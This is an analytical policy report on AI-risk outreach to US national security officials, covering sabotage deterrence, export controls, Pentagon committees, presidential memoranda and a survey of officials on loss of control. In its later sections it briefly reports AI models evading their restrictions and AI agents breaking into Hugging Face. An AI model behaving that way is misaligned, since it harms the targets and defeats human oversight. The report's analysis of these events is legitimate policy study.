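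Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, argued that a country facing MAIM's threat of sabotage would lose its AI programme if it gave in, and much the same thing if it defied the threat and was attacked, but that defiance would leave it some chance of success. To make giving in the better choice, the rival would have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI, and MAIM would then look much more like an ordinary threat of war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can still be useful even if it fails to stop a determined country, because protecting a project against sabotage takes time and money and would reveal the country's intentions.

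In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives rough probabilities for a scenario in which the United States is ahead and China has to respond. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that China would do enough damage to delay American development by at least six months and, if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down.

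Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent, Delaney's estimate of the chance that sabotage would slow AI in the way Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict. By the same numbers, the chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down is about 17 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). These are one analyst's estimates and each depends on the one before, but they suggest that the plan carries more than a remote risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja would say that the danger comes from trying to build superintelligence unilaterally, and that an unregulated race would be worse.

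Other RAND analysts have tried to make the security argument without recommending sabotage. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends that rivals show restraint, reassure one another and make themselves more resilient. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose strengthening the American AI industry against attack and preparing defences against a rival's new military capabilities, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down. Their advice conflicts directly with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable.

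Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, compares AI competition to a marathon in which countries accumulate the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that manages risk well could finish ahead of one that built the most advanced system first. This framing may be the easiest for a cautious official to defend to a hawkish superior, because it makes safety part of competing with China.

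### The danger of calling it a race

In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that the language of a race could do harm even without an actual race. They thought that either the language or a race itself could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They also asked how AI researchers should respond. By then, some of those researchers were starting to meet officials in Washington.

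Suppose an American company is considering three more months of safety tests. If its managers believe the nearest rival is a year behind, they will expect the delay to cost some sales, but it will look reckless if they believe that China is one month behind and that whoever finishes first will dominate the world. Managers in Beijing can read the American speeches too and may shorten their own tests in response, even if each side is wrong about the other.

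ÓhÉigeartaigh returned to the theme in 2025, when politicians of both parties were already comparing the AI contest to the Cold War. That year a Washington Examiner opinion article, *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, described a paper in which Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman use game theory to argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. They expect such a race to increase the risks of great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. Like Hendrycks and his co-authors, they think rivals would find the prospect of an enemy's superintelligence intolerable, but they treat this as a reason not to race at all.

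Exaggerated claims about what AI can do could be dangerous even if nobody builds a superintelligence. In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon doubts that AGI would let any country safely attack a nuclear power. The defender could use decoys, disconnect its systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons, and the attacker could never test its plan under real conditions. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe. If a briefing convinces a president that a rival is months away from being able to disarm the United States, the president may order an attack, even if Fearon is right to doubt that the rival could do it.

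The claim that AI could decide the balance of power is one of the best ways for researchers to get an official's attention, but it is also the claim most likely to provoke a preventive attack. Researchers could reduce this danger by telling officials how uncertain the claim is, though officials would then pay somewhat less attention to it.

### Who decides what is safe enough?

Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have used the idea of an arms race, along with speculative talk of existential risk, to replace established safety engineering with something vaguer. They call this "safety revisionism", and they think it helps the military adopt systems that would fail the older tests.

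Engineers traditionally start by asking how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, suggested that nuclear power should expose people to no more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, which he thought comparable to the ordinary risks of life. He wanted experts to measure the danger and democratic institutions to decide how much of it to accept. The Pentagon's standard for military equipment also sets thresholds for acceptable risk. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI has no agreed threshold, so its developers choose their own.

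The missing threshold matters because AI developers use familiar safety terms in less demanding ways. A company that says it has "red-teamed" a model usually means that people tried to make the model misbehave and that the company fixed some of what they found. This is useful, but a commander still won't know how often the model will mistake a bus for a missile launcher. Another such term is "safety case", which in traditional engineering means an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular job. That argument is hard to make for a general-purpose model, which can be used for thousands of jobs.

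Khlaaf and Myers West use the national security framing themselves. They warn that unreliable models would give adversaries weaknesses to exploit, so lowering standards in the name of beating China might leave the United States worse off. They object mainly to the arms race argument and to the people who decide what counts as safe.

The history of AI risk outreach fits only part of this account. In 2020, the Future of Life Institute and its partners asked the Pentagon for more testing and less haste, the opposite of what Khlaaf and Myers West describe. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memo accepting the risk of "imperfect alignment" fits better, because it used a term from AI safety research where a safety engineer would have wanted a failure rate. But the memo does not show that safety groups persuaded him to lower any standard, and he had other reasons to want AI quickly.

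AI safety researchers can also reasonably defend their newer methods. Engineers could estimate a reactor's risk by studying how its pumps and valves fail, but nobody has a comparable record of failures for a system more capable than its designers. That may justify new kinds of tests for loss of control, but a supplier should still have to show how often today's models make mistakes in the job the military bought them for.

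### Did risk-minded groups feed hostility to China?

The best test of this charge is the chip export controls that the Biden administration imposed on China in October 2022. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* argued that the controls gave "every indication" of having been directed by CSET. Its evidence was that senior White House officials who could shape the controls had come from CSET and had already called for using export rules to slow China's progress on AI.

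That shows the officials had the opportunity and already held the view, but not that worry about catastrophe produced the policy. Ben Buchanan and many China hawks had their own reasons to want the restrictions. The donors have also paid for more conciliatory work. Open Philanthropy and Founders Pledge are among those supporting the RAND initiative that co-commissioned the papers by Kreps and colleagues, several of which warn against an unrestrained race.

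Someone whose main fear is loss of control can still make a good case for export controls. The most capable models need large numbers of advanced chips. If controls increased the American lead from six months to two years, American companies could spend a year on safety research and still finish first. Controls can also keep chips away from buyers who would misuse them, and the United States could offer to relax the controls in return for an agreement. Rules that let officials check where chips are would also help inspectors verify the agreement, and Hendrycks and Khoja include location checks among their proposed verification methods.

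Export controls don't make anyone use the extra time for safety, which weakens this case. Competing American companies may use it to build faster, whatever China does. Richard Danzig's warning that a large lead can make rivals careless also applies. And if China responds by building its own chip industry, Washington will lose its bargaining position and some of its knowledge of what China can build.

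Opponents of export controls can say DeepSeek succeeded because scarcity pushed Chinese engineers to get more out of fewer chips, which would help them in any future race. Supporters can reply that the company would have done better with more chips. Delaney thinks China's shortage of computing power might keep it from competing even if it had copies of the best American models. The controls probably both slow Chinese training and make China less trusting. Which effect matters more for catastrophic risk depends partly on what American developers do with their lead.

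### Would the rivalry exist anyway?

The evidence suggests that the researchers did not create the contest between the United States and China. China announced its Made in China 2025 industrial plan in 2015 and a national AI plan in 2017, before most of the researchers' outreach to American officials. Congress created the NSCAI when that outreach was just starting. Even Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh acknowledged that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes in strategy.

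AI risk researchers may have changed what the United States and China think they are competing for. A contest over chips, exports and drones can go on for decades without a winner, but a race to superintelligence might seem to have a finish line. Arnold notes in AI Frontiers that all the major American laboratories say they are aiming for AGI or superintelligence, while the leading Chinese ones describe their goal as national AI leadership by 2030. Delaney adds that more of the influential people in China seem to doubt that language models will ever lead to superintelligence.

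Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts understand the strategic importance of AI as well as American analysts do. This is a sensible assumption for military planners, who have to prepare for a capable opponent. But American officials who act on it could help make it true by persuading Beijing that superintelligence is worth racing to build. Chinese planning documents from before and after *Superintelligence Strategy* would be the best evidence of whether this has happened, but outsiders are unlikely to see the most important ones.

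### Would security agencies slow AI down?

So far, Pentagon policy has favored adopting AI quickly. Quaranto, who writes about peacebuilding, cites a strategy Hegseth announced in January to "accelerate America's military AI dominance" and make the armed forces "AI-first". The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic suggests the same preference. Both are evidence that a department will want more AI, and want it sooner, if it is told that AI is decisive.

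The government can also use security powers to stop a product, as the Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic's models showed, and few consumer regulators could have acted so quickly. But agencies can control who gets a model without making its developer test it for longer. Researchers who want slower development would need officials to use the same powers to slow it, against the wishes of other officials who want the technology.

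Security experts also disagree about whether slower is safer. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps suggests that the most dangerous time may be a long period before AGI when governments have to guess what their rivals can do, and that a faster, more open race might shorten it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks the speed itself is the problem. He says that companies already cut corners to keep up with each other, and expects the consequences to get worse as the systems become more capable. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast. But the more decisive governments believe AGI to be, the more they will want to hide their progress, so the race she describes seems less likely than the one Brundage fears.

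### Can cooperation with China survive the framing?

Some cooperation with China has continued since the United States imposed chip controls in October 2022. China proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, signed the Bletchley Declaration that November, and a year later joined the United States in affirming human control of nuclear weapons. Wasil and Durgin quote a Chinese standards body that told companies to be careful with models that can deceive people or copy or modify themselves. They also quote a joint statement in which scientists from China and Western countries recommended red lines that would require the immediate shutdown of an AI system.

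The same collection shows that the security framing makes cooperation with China harder. China insists in its governance initiative that every country should share in the benefits of AI, while chip controls are meant to deny China some of them. China was also outside the network of AI safety institutes that the United States, Britain and others agreed to form in 2024. The commitments China did make were modest, since neither it nor the United States had to delay a model, admit an inspector or give up a chip.

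A more demanding agreement would be difficult because civilian and military uses of AI look much the same from outside. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that normal arms control would require inspectors to look too deeply into a country's military and commercial secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree on ways to tell military AI from civilian AI, perhaps by using different hardware. Each side would have to concede less than under a limit on AI itself, but rivals would still have to share technical standards.

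Supporters of MAIM think fear will lead the American and Chinese governments to negotiate, because neither would accept a limit it could not enforce. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", which makes it an unpromising way to start a negotiation. Rivals have sometimes negotiated under threat, as the Americans and Soviets did, though by then each could already destroy the other. The AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 will test the supporters' claim properly only if it requires one government to give up something it wants.

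## How much has outreach changed policy, and what limits it?

Outreach has probably influenced the wording of a few US policies and made some officials more familiar with the risks of advanced AI, but nobody has publicly shown that it changed a major decision. Proof would be hard to find even if it had, because most of the evidence would be in private conversations and unpublished drafts.

### What would count as proof

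A convincing claim that outreach influenced a policy would need five kinds of evidence. The idea should appear in the researchers' outreach before it appears in government documents, and the officials who wrote the policy should have met the people who proposed it. The final text should share something distinctive with the proposal, such as an unusual phrase or number. Someone in government should confirm where the idea came from, and nothing else should be enough to explain the result.

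Each kind of evidence is weak by itself. Researchers who propose something early may have seen where policy was heading, and officials meet many people whose advice they ignore. Similar wording can come from shared reading, which may explain why the NSCAI's report matched parts of the 2020 joint comment. Insiders may overstate an ally's influence, or may not know what a colleague had read.

The hardest part of showing that outreach changed a policy is ruling out other causes, because most successful provisions have several supporters. Suppose three groups ask a senator for the same clause, and any one of them could have persuaded her. She would have acted even if one of them had not asked, but she might not have if none had. It is therefore fairer to ask whether outreach made a policy more likely, earlier or different in form than whether it was the only cause.

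### The memorandum of October 2024

President Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 on 24 October 2024, directing the security agencies to adopt AI faster and making the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact with companies for voluntary tests of new models. An accompanying framework barred agencies from certain uses of AI, including removing people from the President's decisions about nuclear weapons.

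The October 2024 national security memorandum on AI was less of a success for AI risk researchers than it looks, because the outside testing and human control they had wanted were already government policy. The rule on human control of nuclear weapons repeated the wording of the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and the US AI Safety Institute had signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic two months before the memorandum.

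Officials wrote the memorandum because Biden's 2023 executive order required it. The requirement was in Section 4, which Senator Ted Cruz linked more closely to RAND than any other part of the order, so RAND may have helped start the process that led to the memorandum. But this is little evidence of who shaped the text, which officials finished a year later. Ben Buchanan, the former CSET researcher, was advising the White House on AI at the time, but he had his own views.

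On 5 June 2026, less than 20 months after Biden signed the memorandum, President Donald Trump replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called Biden's version outdated and blamed it for "ideological mandates" and for making the military depend on single vendors. Trump also rescinded the associated guidance, which appears to include the framework's nuclear rule. The similar principle in the NDAA for fiscal 2025 survived.

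### A Pentagon committee on AI that does not exist yet

Outsiders have a better claim to have influenced the NDAA for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the provision, which required the Secretary of Defense to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, with the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in charge. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the Pentagon's chief AI officer.

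The committee deals with AI more advanced than any existing system, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". Its members have to forecast how such systems might develop, study what adversaries are doing and write a policy for adopting and governing them. They also have to assess whether people could override the systems, and describe guardrails that would keep people making the appropriate decisions "to the extent practical". In 2025, Congress assigned this work to some of the most senior people in the Pentagon, seven years after Baum found that defence officials thought AGI too distant to deserve their immediate attention.

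Lawfare, a publication on national security law, pointed out that the act does not define AGI. The committee could therefore focus on whichever systems its members find most useful. The act also does not require its members to consult outside researchers, though the Secretary can add representatives of regional innovation centres.

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, introduced a bill in July 2025 to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), has the same deadline as the final law, 1 April 2026. By December, when House and Senate negotiators released their compromise, the committee's name had changed to "Artificial Intelligence Futures". DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) still used the earlier term in its headline.

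The clearest claim of outside influence comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. The advocacy group writes that it "helped shape both House and Senate versions" of one provision. It also says it "directly advocated" for a section on the security of AI systems and helped another, on assessing AI models, survive the final negotiations. It claims no part in the other two "wins", which makes its account somewhat more believable. But it doesn't identify the words it contributed or cite anyone in Congress who confirms its role.

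| Evidence of influence | Memorandum of October 2024 | Committee on future AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outreach came first | Partly, since the nuclear rule repeated a 2022 policy | Yes, since the joint comment of 2020 had asked for official forecasts to cover AGI |
| Officials met the people with the idea | Yes for the 2023 order, unclear for the memorandum | Probably, if Americans for Responsible Innovation's account is right |
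| Distinctive shared wording | No public example | No public example |
| Confirmation from inside government | No public example | No public example |
| No other sufficient cause | No, because the 2023 order required a memorandum | No, because competition with China was also a reason for it |

On this evidence, advocates may well have influenced the form of the committee, but any claim that they influenced the memorandum is mostly guesswork. Concern about China would have been enough for many members to vote for the committee. It mattered to Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, who wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March 2026 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had "caught much of our national security community by surprise".

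*Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), from the office of Senator Jim Banks, reproduces the letter, in which Banks suggested six subjects for the committee. One is whether AI could become so good at AI research that its capabilities grow very quickly, and whether that could give one country a lasting lead. Others are how China might sabotage American AI development and how the United States could detect secret data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had raised the same problems a year earlier, and Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow, but he named no source for his questions in the letter. All six subjects concern China, and Banks did not ask how the United States might lose control of its own systems, so an idea from AI risk research had reached him mainly as a question about rivalry with China.

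The public does not know whether the committee has done any work. Banks asked for a staff briefing within 60 days. At the end of June, Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign that Hegseth had set the committee up, though the law did not require him to announce it. They noted that Congress had given it no staff or budget of its own, and that its members might meet only three or four times before their report was due. Busy members could also delegate the work to subordinates with less authority. The report is due on 31 January 2027. Its unclassified part must be public, so outsiders will see what the committee concluded about human control. The committee expires at the end of 2027.

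### What do security professionals believe?

Outreach may change what officials believe long before it changes a law, and surveys can measure those beliefs. The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit that also works on nuclear command, started such a survey in October 2025 with support from the Future of Life Institute. According to *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025), the institute wanted to know when policymakers expected very advanced AI, how they rated the risk of losing control of it, and how much risk they would accept.

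The institute invited 350 people to take the survey, and 111 completed it between 30 April and 15 July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87 per cent of respondents had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Almost half of those with government experience had served in the Defense Department, and a third in the Executive Office of the President. The institute offered each respondent $150 and conducted 16 of the surveys as interviews.

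The respondents' median guess for the arrival of AGI was 2032, and 80 per cent expected it by 2035. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent. Only about a quarter thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would kill more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the risk of human extinction within 50 years below 1 per cent. Many must therefore have been imagining a loss of control that people would survive.

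When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked for the main threats from AI to US national security, 72 per cent of respondents put misuse by adversaries in their top three, while only 39 per cent chose people gradually giving up control to AI. Almost all respondents, 96 per cent, wanted people to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, a limit the government had already accepted. One would expect this community to agree most on that limit and worry most about adversaries with or without any outreach.

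The Institute for Security and Technology most emphasized a finding that 61 per cent of respondents thought the risk of an AI catastrophe was at or above the level society should accept. That figure covers only the 56 people who gave definite answers for both the risk and the acceptable limit. Of these, 25 chose a higher range for the risk than for the limit, nine chose the same range and 22 chose a lower one. The nine are ambiguous, because someone who chose 1 to 5 per cent for both might think the risk is 2 per cent and the limit 4. Only the 25, fewer than a quarter of all who took part, clearly thought the risk was too high.

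Selection bias is the larger problem. The institute recruited through its own professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. Over 93 per cent of participants had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. In the foreword, Jack Shanahan, the retired general, and Philip Reiner, who runs the institute, write that the sample was large enough to avoid being "overly biased in either direction", but a larger sample does not correct for who chooses to answer. As a hypothetical example, if half of the 350 invited people were worried about AI, and 40 per cent of the worried and 20 per cent of the others replied, two thirds of the answers would come from worried people. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably contains too many people who consider AI an important issue.

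The survey also has no earlier version to compare with, so it cannot show whether opinions have changed. Baum's impressions from 2018 suggest that they have, but he was describing conversations at a few meetings. The survey cannot show what caused any change either. It closed the day before Hugging Face disclosed that AI agents had attacked the company, so that incident cannot explain the answers. But respondents had already seen several years of rapid AI progress, which might have worried them even without outreach from researchers.

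The written answers are probably more useful to people planning outreach. Respondents complained that the government could not test AI systems independently and relied on companies to explain them. They also knew of no procedure for responding to signs that people were losing control of an AI system. Some rejected AGI as a concept for policy, and one thought companies manipulated its definition to attract investment. A researcher could offer a practical proposal for independent testing or for responding to warning signs without having to persuade respondents that AGI is a useful concept.

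### What gets in the way

Secrecy limits what researchers can learn as well as whom they can meet. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in May 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin mentioned a recent classified briefing on the AI race with China and said such matters were often complicated to discuss in an unclassified setting. She understood China to be six to 12 months behind and refused to "give in" to people with a "dark cloud over this race" (*To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026). Researchers without security clearances cannot examine the classified evidence on China's progress or know whether the briefing covered loss of control. Those with clearances can join such discussions but cannot tell colleagues what they learned.

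American law also allows charities to lobby, or try to influence legislation, only as a limited part of their work. Many can opt for a spending limit of 20% of the first $500,000 they spend on their mission each year, plus a declining share of anything above that, with total lobbying capped at $1 million. A charity with about $250,000 a year, as GCRI had in 2019, could therefore spend about $50,000 on lobbying. The limit applies when a charity urges members of Congress or their aides to support a particular bill, but not when it publishes balanced analysis or discusses most agency rules with officials.

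Charities that want to lobby more often work alongside a separate lobbying group, as the Center for AI Safety does with its Action Fund. Donors cannot deduct gifts to such a group from their taxes, so it is harder to fund. Lobbying rules still allow much of the outreach done since 2018, including workshops and general briefings. They are a greater obstacle when a congressional aide asks for specific wording for a bill.

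A successful briefing can lose its value when the official who received it changes jobs. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Slotkin's subcommittee that he had inherited a list of 14 critical technologies in May 2025 and cut it to six. The new list included applied AI, but anyone who had spent years persuading his predecessors to prioritise one of the dropped subjects had to start again. Trump's plan to halve the National Security Council's staff, also reported that month, threatened researchers' relationships with many other officials.

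Officials and members of Congress have little time for any one subject. The same hearing covered drones, missiles and laboratories as well as AI, and the four Pentagon witnesses each had five minutes for an opening statement. A researcher who needs half an hour to explain loss of control will rarely get that long with the people who make the final decision, which is one reason so much outreach goes to aides.

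Uncertain forecasts make it harder to get officials' time. In the AI Risk Barometer, the middle half of the estimates of the chance of losing control of AI ranged from 15 to 75 per cent. An official who believed the low figure might order a study, while one who believed the high figure might want to stop development. Seventeen respondents gave forecasts that contradicted themselves, such as a later date for a 50 per cent chance of an event than for a 90 per cent chance. These respondents had unusual experience of AI policy, so a briefer cannot assume that an ordinary official will know what to do with a probability.

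Confidentiality makes it hard to learn from this outreach. The Freedom of Information Act, which made the NSCAI's emails public, does not apply to Congress or to the National Security Council's staff, so nobody can use it to find out who sent a senator's aide a draft of Section 1535, or what the council's staff discussed with outsiders while writing the 2024 memorandum. Biden's presidential records become open to requests in 2030, though he can restrict confidential advice for up to 12 years. Until then, outsiders depend on what participants choose to say. Neither side has much reason to publicise failed approaches, so these are especially likely to stay hidden, and the public record may make outreach look more successful than it was.

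### Did it depend on the Democrats?

Events in 2025 suggested that outreach had relied too heavily on one administration. After revoking Biden's executive order, Trump told officials on 23 January to end measures that had come from it. His AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", followed in July. It described a contest for "global dominance" and called for an end to unnecessary regulation (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). Researchers who had spent years getting to know Biden's advisers now needed other contacts.

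Advocates had Republican allies in Congress, including Rounds and Banks, and Republicans controlled both chambers when Congress created the committee on future AI. Trump had dismantled Biden's policy on AGI and other advanced AI, but he signed a law that required the Pentagon to plan for it. It probably helped that the advocates' proposal also addressed China. Dependence on one party's officials was therefore a serious weakness of the work with Biden's White House, but not of outreach as a whole.

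Trump's policy changed in June 2026. In an executive order on 2 June, he authorised the National Security Agency to decide which models were advanced enough for the government to examine before release, with their developers' consent. Three days later, in NSPM-11, he ordered rapid adoption of AI throughout the security agencies, but also required AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and told agencies to prioritise research on making them so.

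Observers disagreed about what the memorandum meant. Klare saw the two directives as a move towards caution, because the administration's earlier statements had contained few such restraints. But Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) argued that the memorandum put adoption before governance. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC accused the administration of paying only "lip service" to constitutional rights.

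The text of NSPM-11 supports parts of each reading. Trump defined controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system, which a researcher worried about loss of control would welcome. But he was at least as concerned about the companies that supply AI as about the systems themselves. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable or significantly alter a system the military relies on, an obvious response to the dispute with Anthropic. The public text does not mention AGI, loss of control or nuclear weapons, though Trump also ordered a classified annex.

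In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI supported him. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, rejected the idea on 23 September as "unilateral disarmament". He added that up to two million people a week were using the department's AI platform. Trump also opposed new guardrails and called resistance to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy".

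Within a week, however, the administration had made two agreements. After Trump met President Xi Jinping, the administration announced an AI dialogue with China and, according to Axios, a channel for reporting AI incidents. GCRI and its partners had asked the NSCAI for similar contacts six years earlier. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

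The accord is voluntary, which suited both the companies and the White House. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president promoted it as a way to work with the companies instead of regulating them. The external auditor is a much weaker version of the assessor that Jeff Alstott of RAND proposed in 2023. The accord is more likely to have come from the companies than from the researchers, since the companies' chief executives had been discussing similar ideas in public for two weeks and had to agree to the terms.

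Trump then put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force to carry out the accord. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the industry create its own organisation to set safety and security standards. The article covers proposals for the force that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published within days of its creation. Think tanks had offered Biden's officials advice in much the same way. If the industry writes the standards, though, outside researchers may need to persuade companies before they persuade the government.

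In November, the Pentagon adopted the same language. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the department changed the office's name but not its mission, and that its existing programmes continued. Naming an office after something more advanced than AGI shows how respectable the idea had become, but it doesn't commit anyone to preparing for the risks.

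Because the Democrats won the November elections, groups that found Republican sponsors in 2025 will have to work with new Democratic committee leaders from January, while a Republican still runs the executive branch. Provisions that both parties support are the most likely to survive the change.

### Did early ideas last?

In 2018, GCRI hoped that ideas introduced early would shape policy for years, and some did last. The Pentagon's 2012 phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" was still in the senators' draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill. NSPM-11 makes the phrase less secure, because in it Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive containing the phrase within 90 days and to review that directive every year.

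Voluntary testing of advanced models before release continued after the administration that started it left office. Biden gave the work to the AI Safety Institute in 2024, and Trump gave the National Security Agency a large part in it in 2026. Alstott's proposal for mandatory assessments made no progress under either president. The ideas that lasted longest tended to require little of the companies or the armed forces, which may explain their survival more than how early they were proposed.

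### Events or arguments?

Recent policy changes often followed events more closely than they followed outreach. Klare attributes the June 2026 shift to AI models that evaded their restrictions, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, and the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Banks cited DeepSeek's success as a reason for the Pentagon to study advanced AI. The September agreements came two months after AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

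One advocate has said much the same about his own cause. Brendan Steinhauser, who co-founded a campaign for AI safety legislation in 2024, told The New York Times in February 2026 that the politics had shifted towards his side. By Klare's account, he said this was "mostly because the capabilities are increasing". Campaigners usually have reason to claim credit, so his explanation is more credible for attributing most of the shift to the technology.

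Officials can draw different policy conclusions from the same event. DeepSeek's success gave both sides of the debate over export controls an argument. The Mythos model made cyber security urgent, but the government could have required licences, set up voluntary reviews or done nothing. The model's abilities brought the subject to Trump's attention, but lobbying by people with direct access to him helped determine how much his June order would require.
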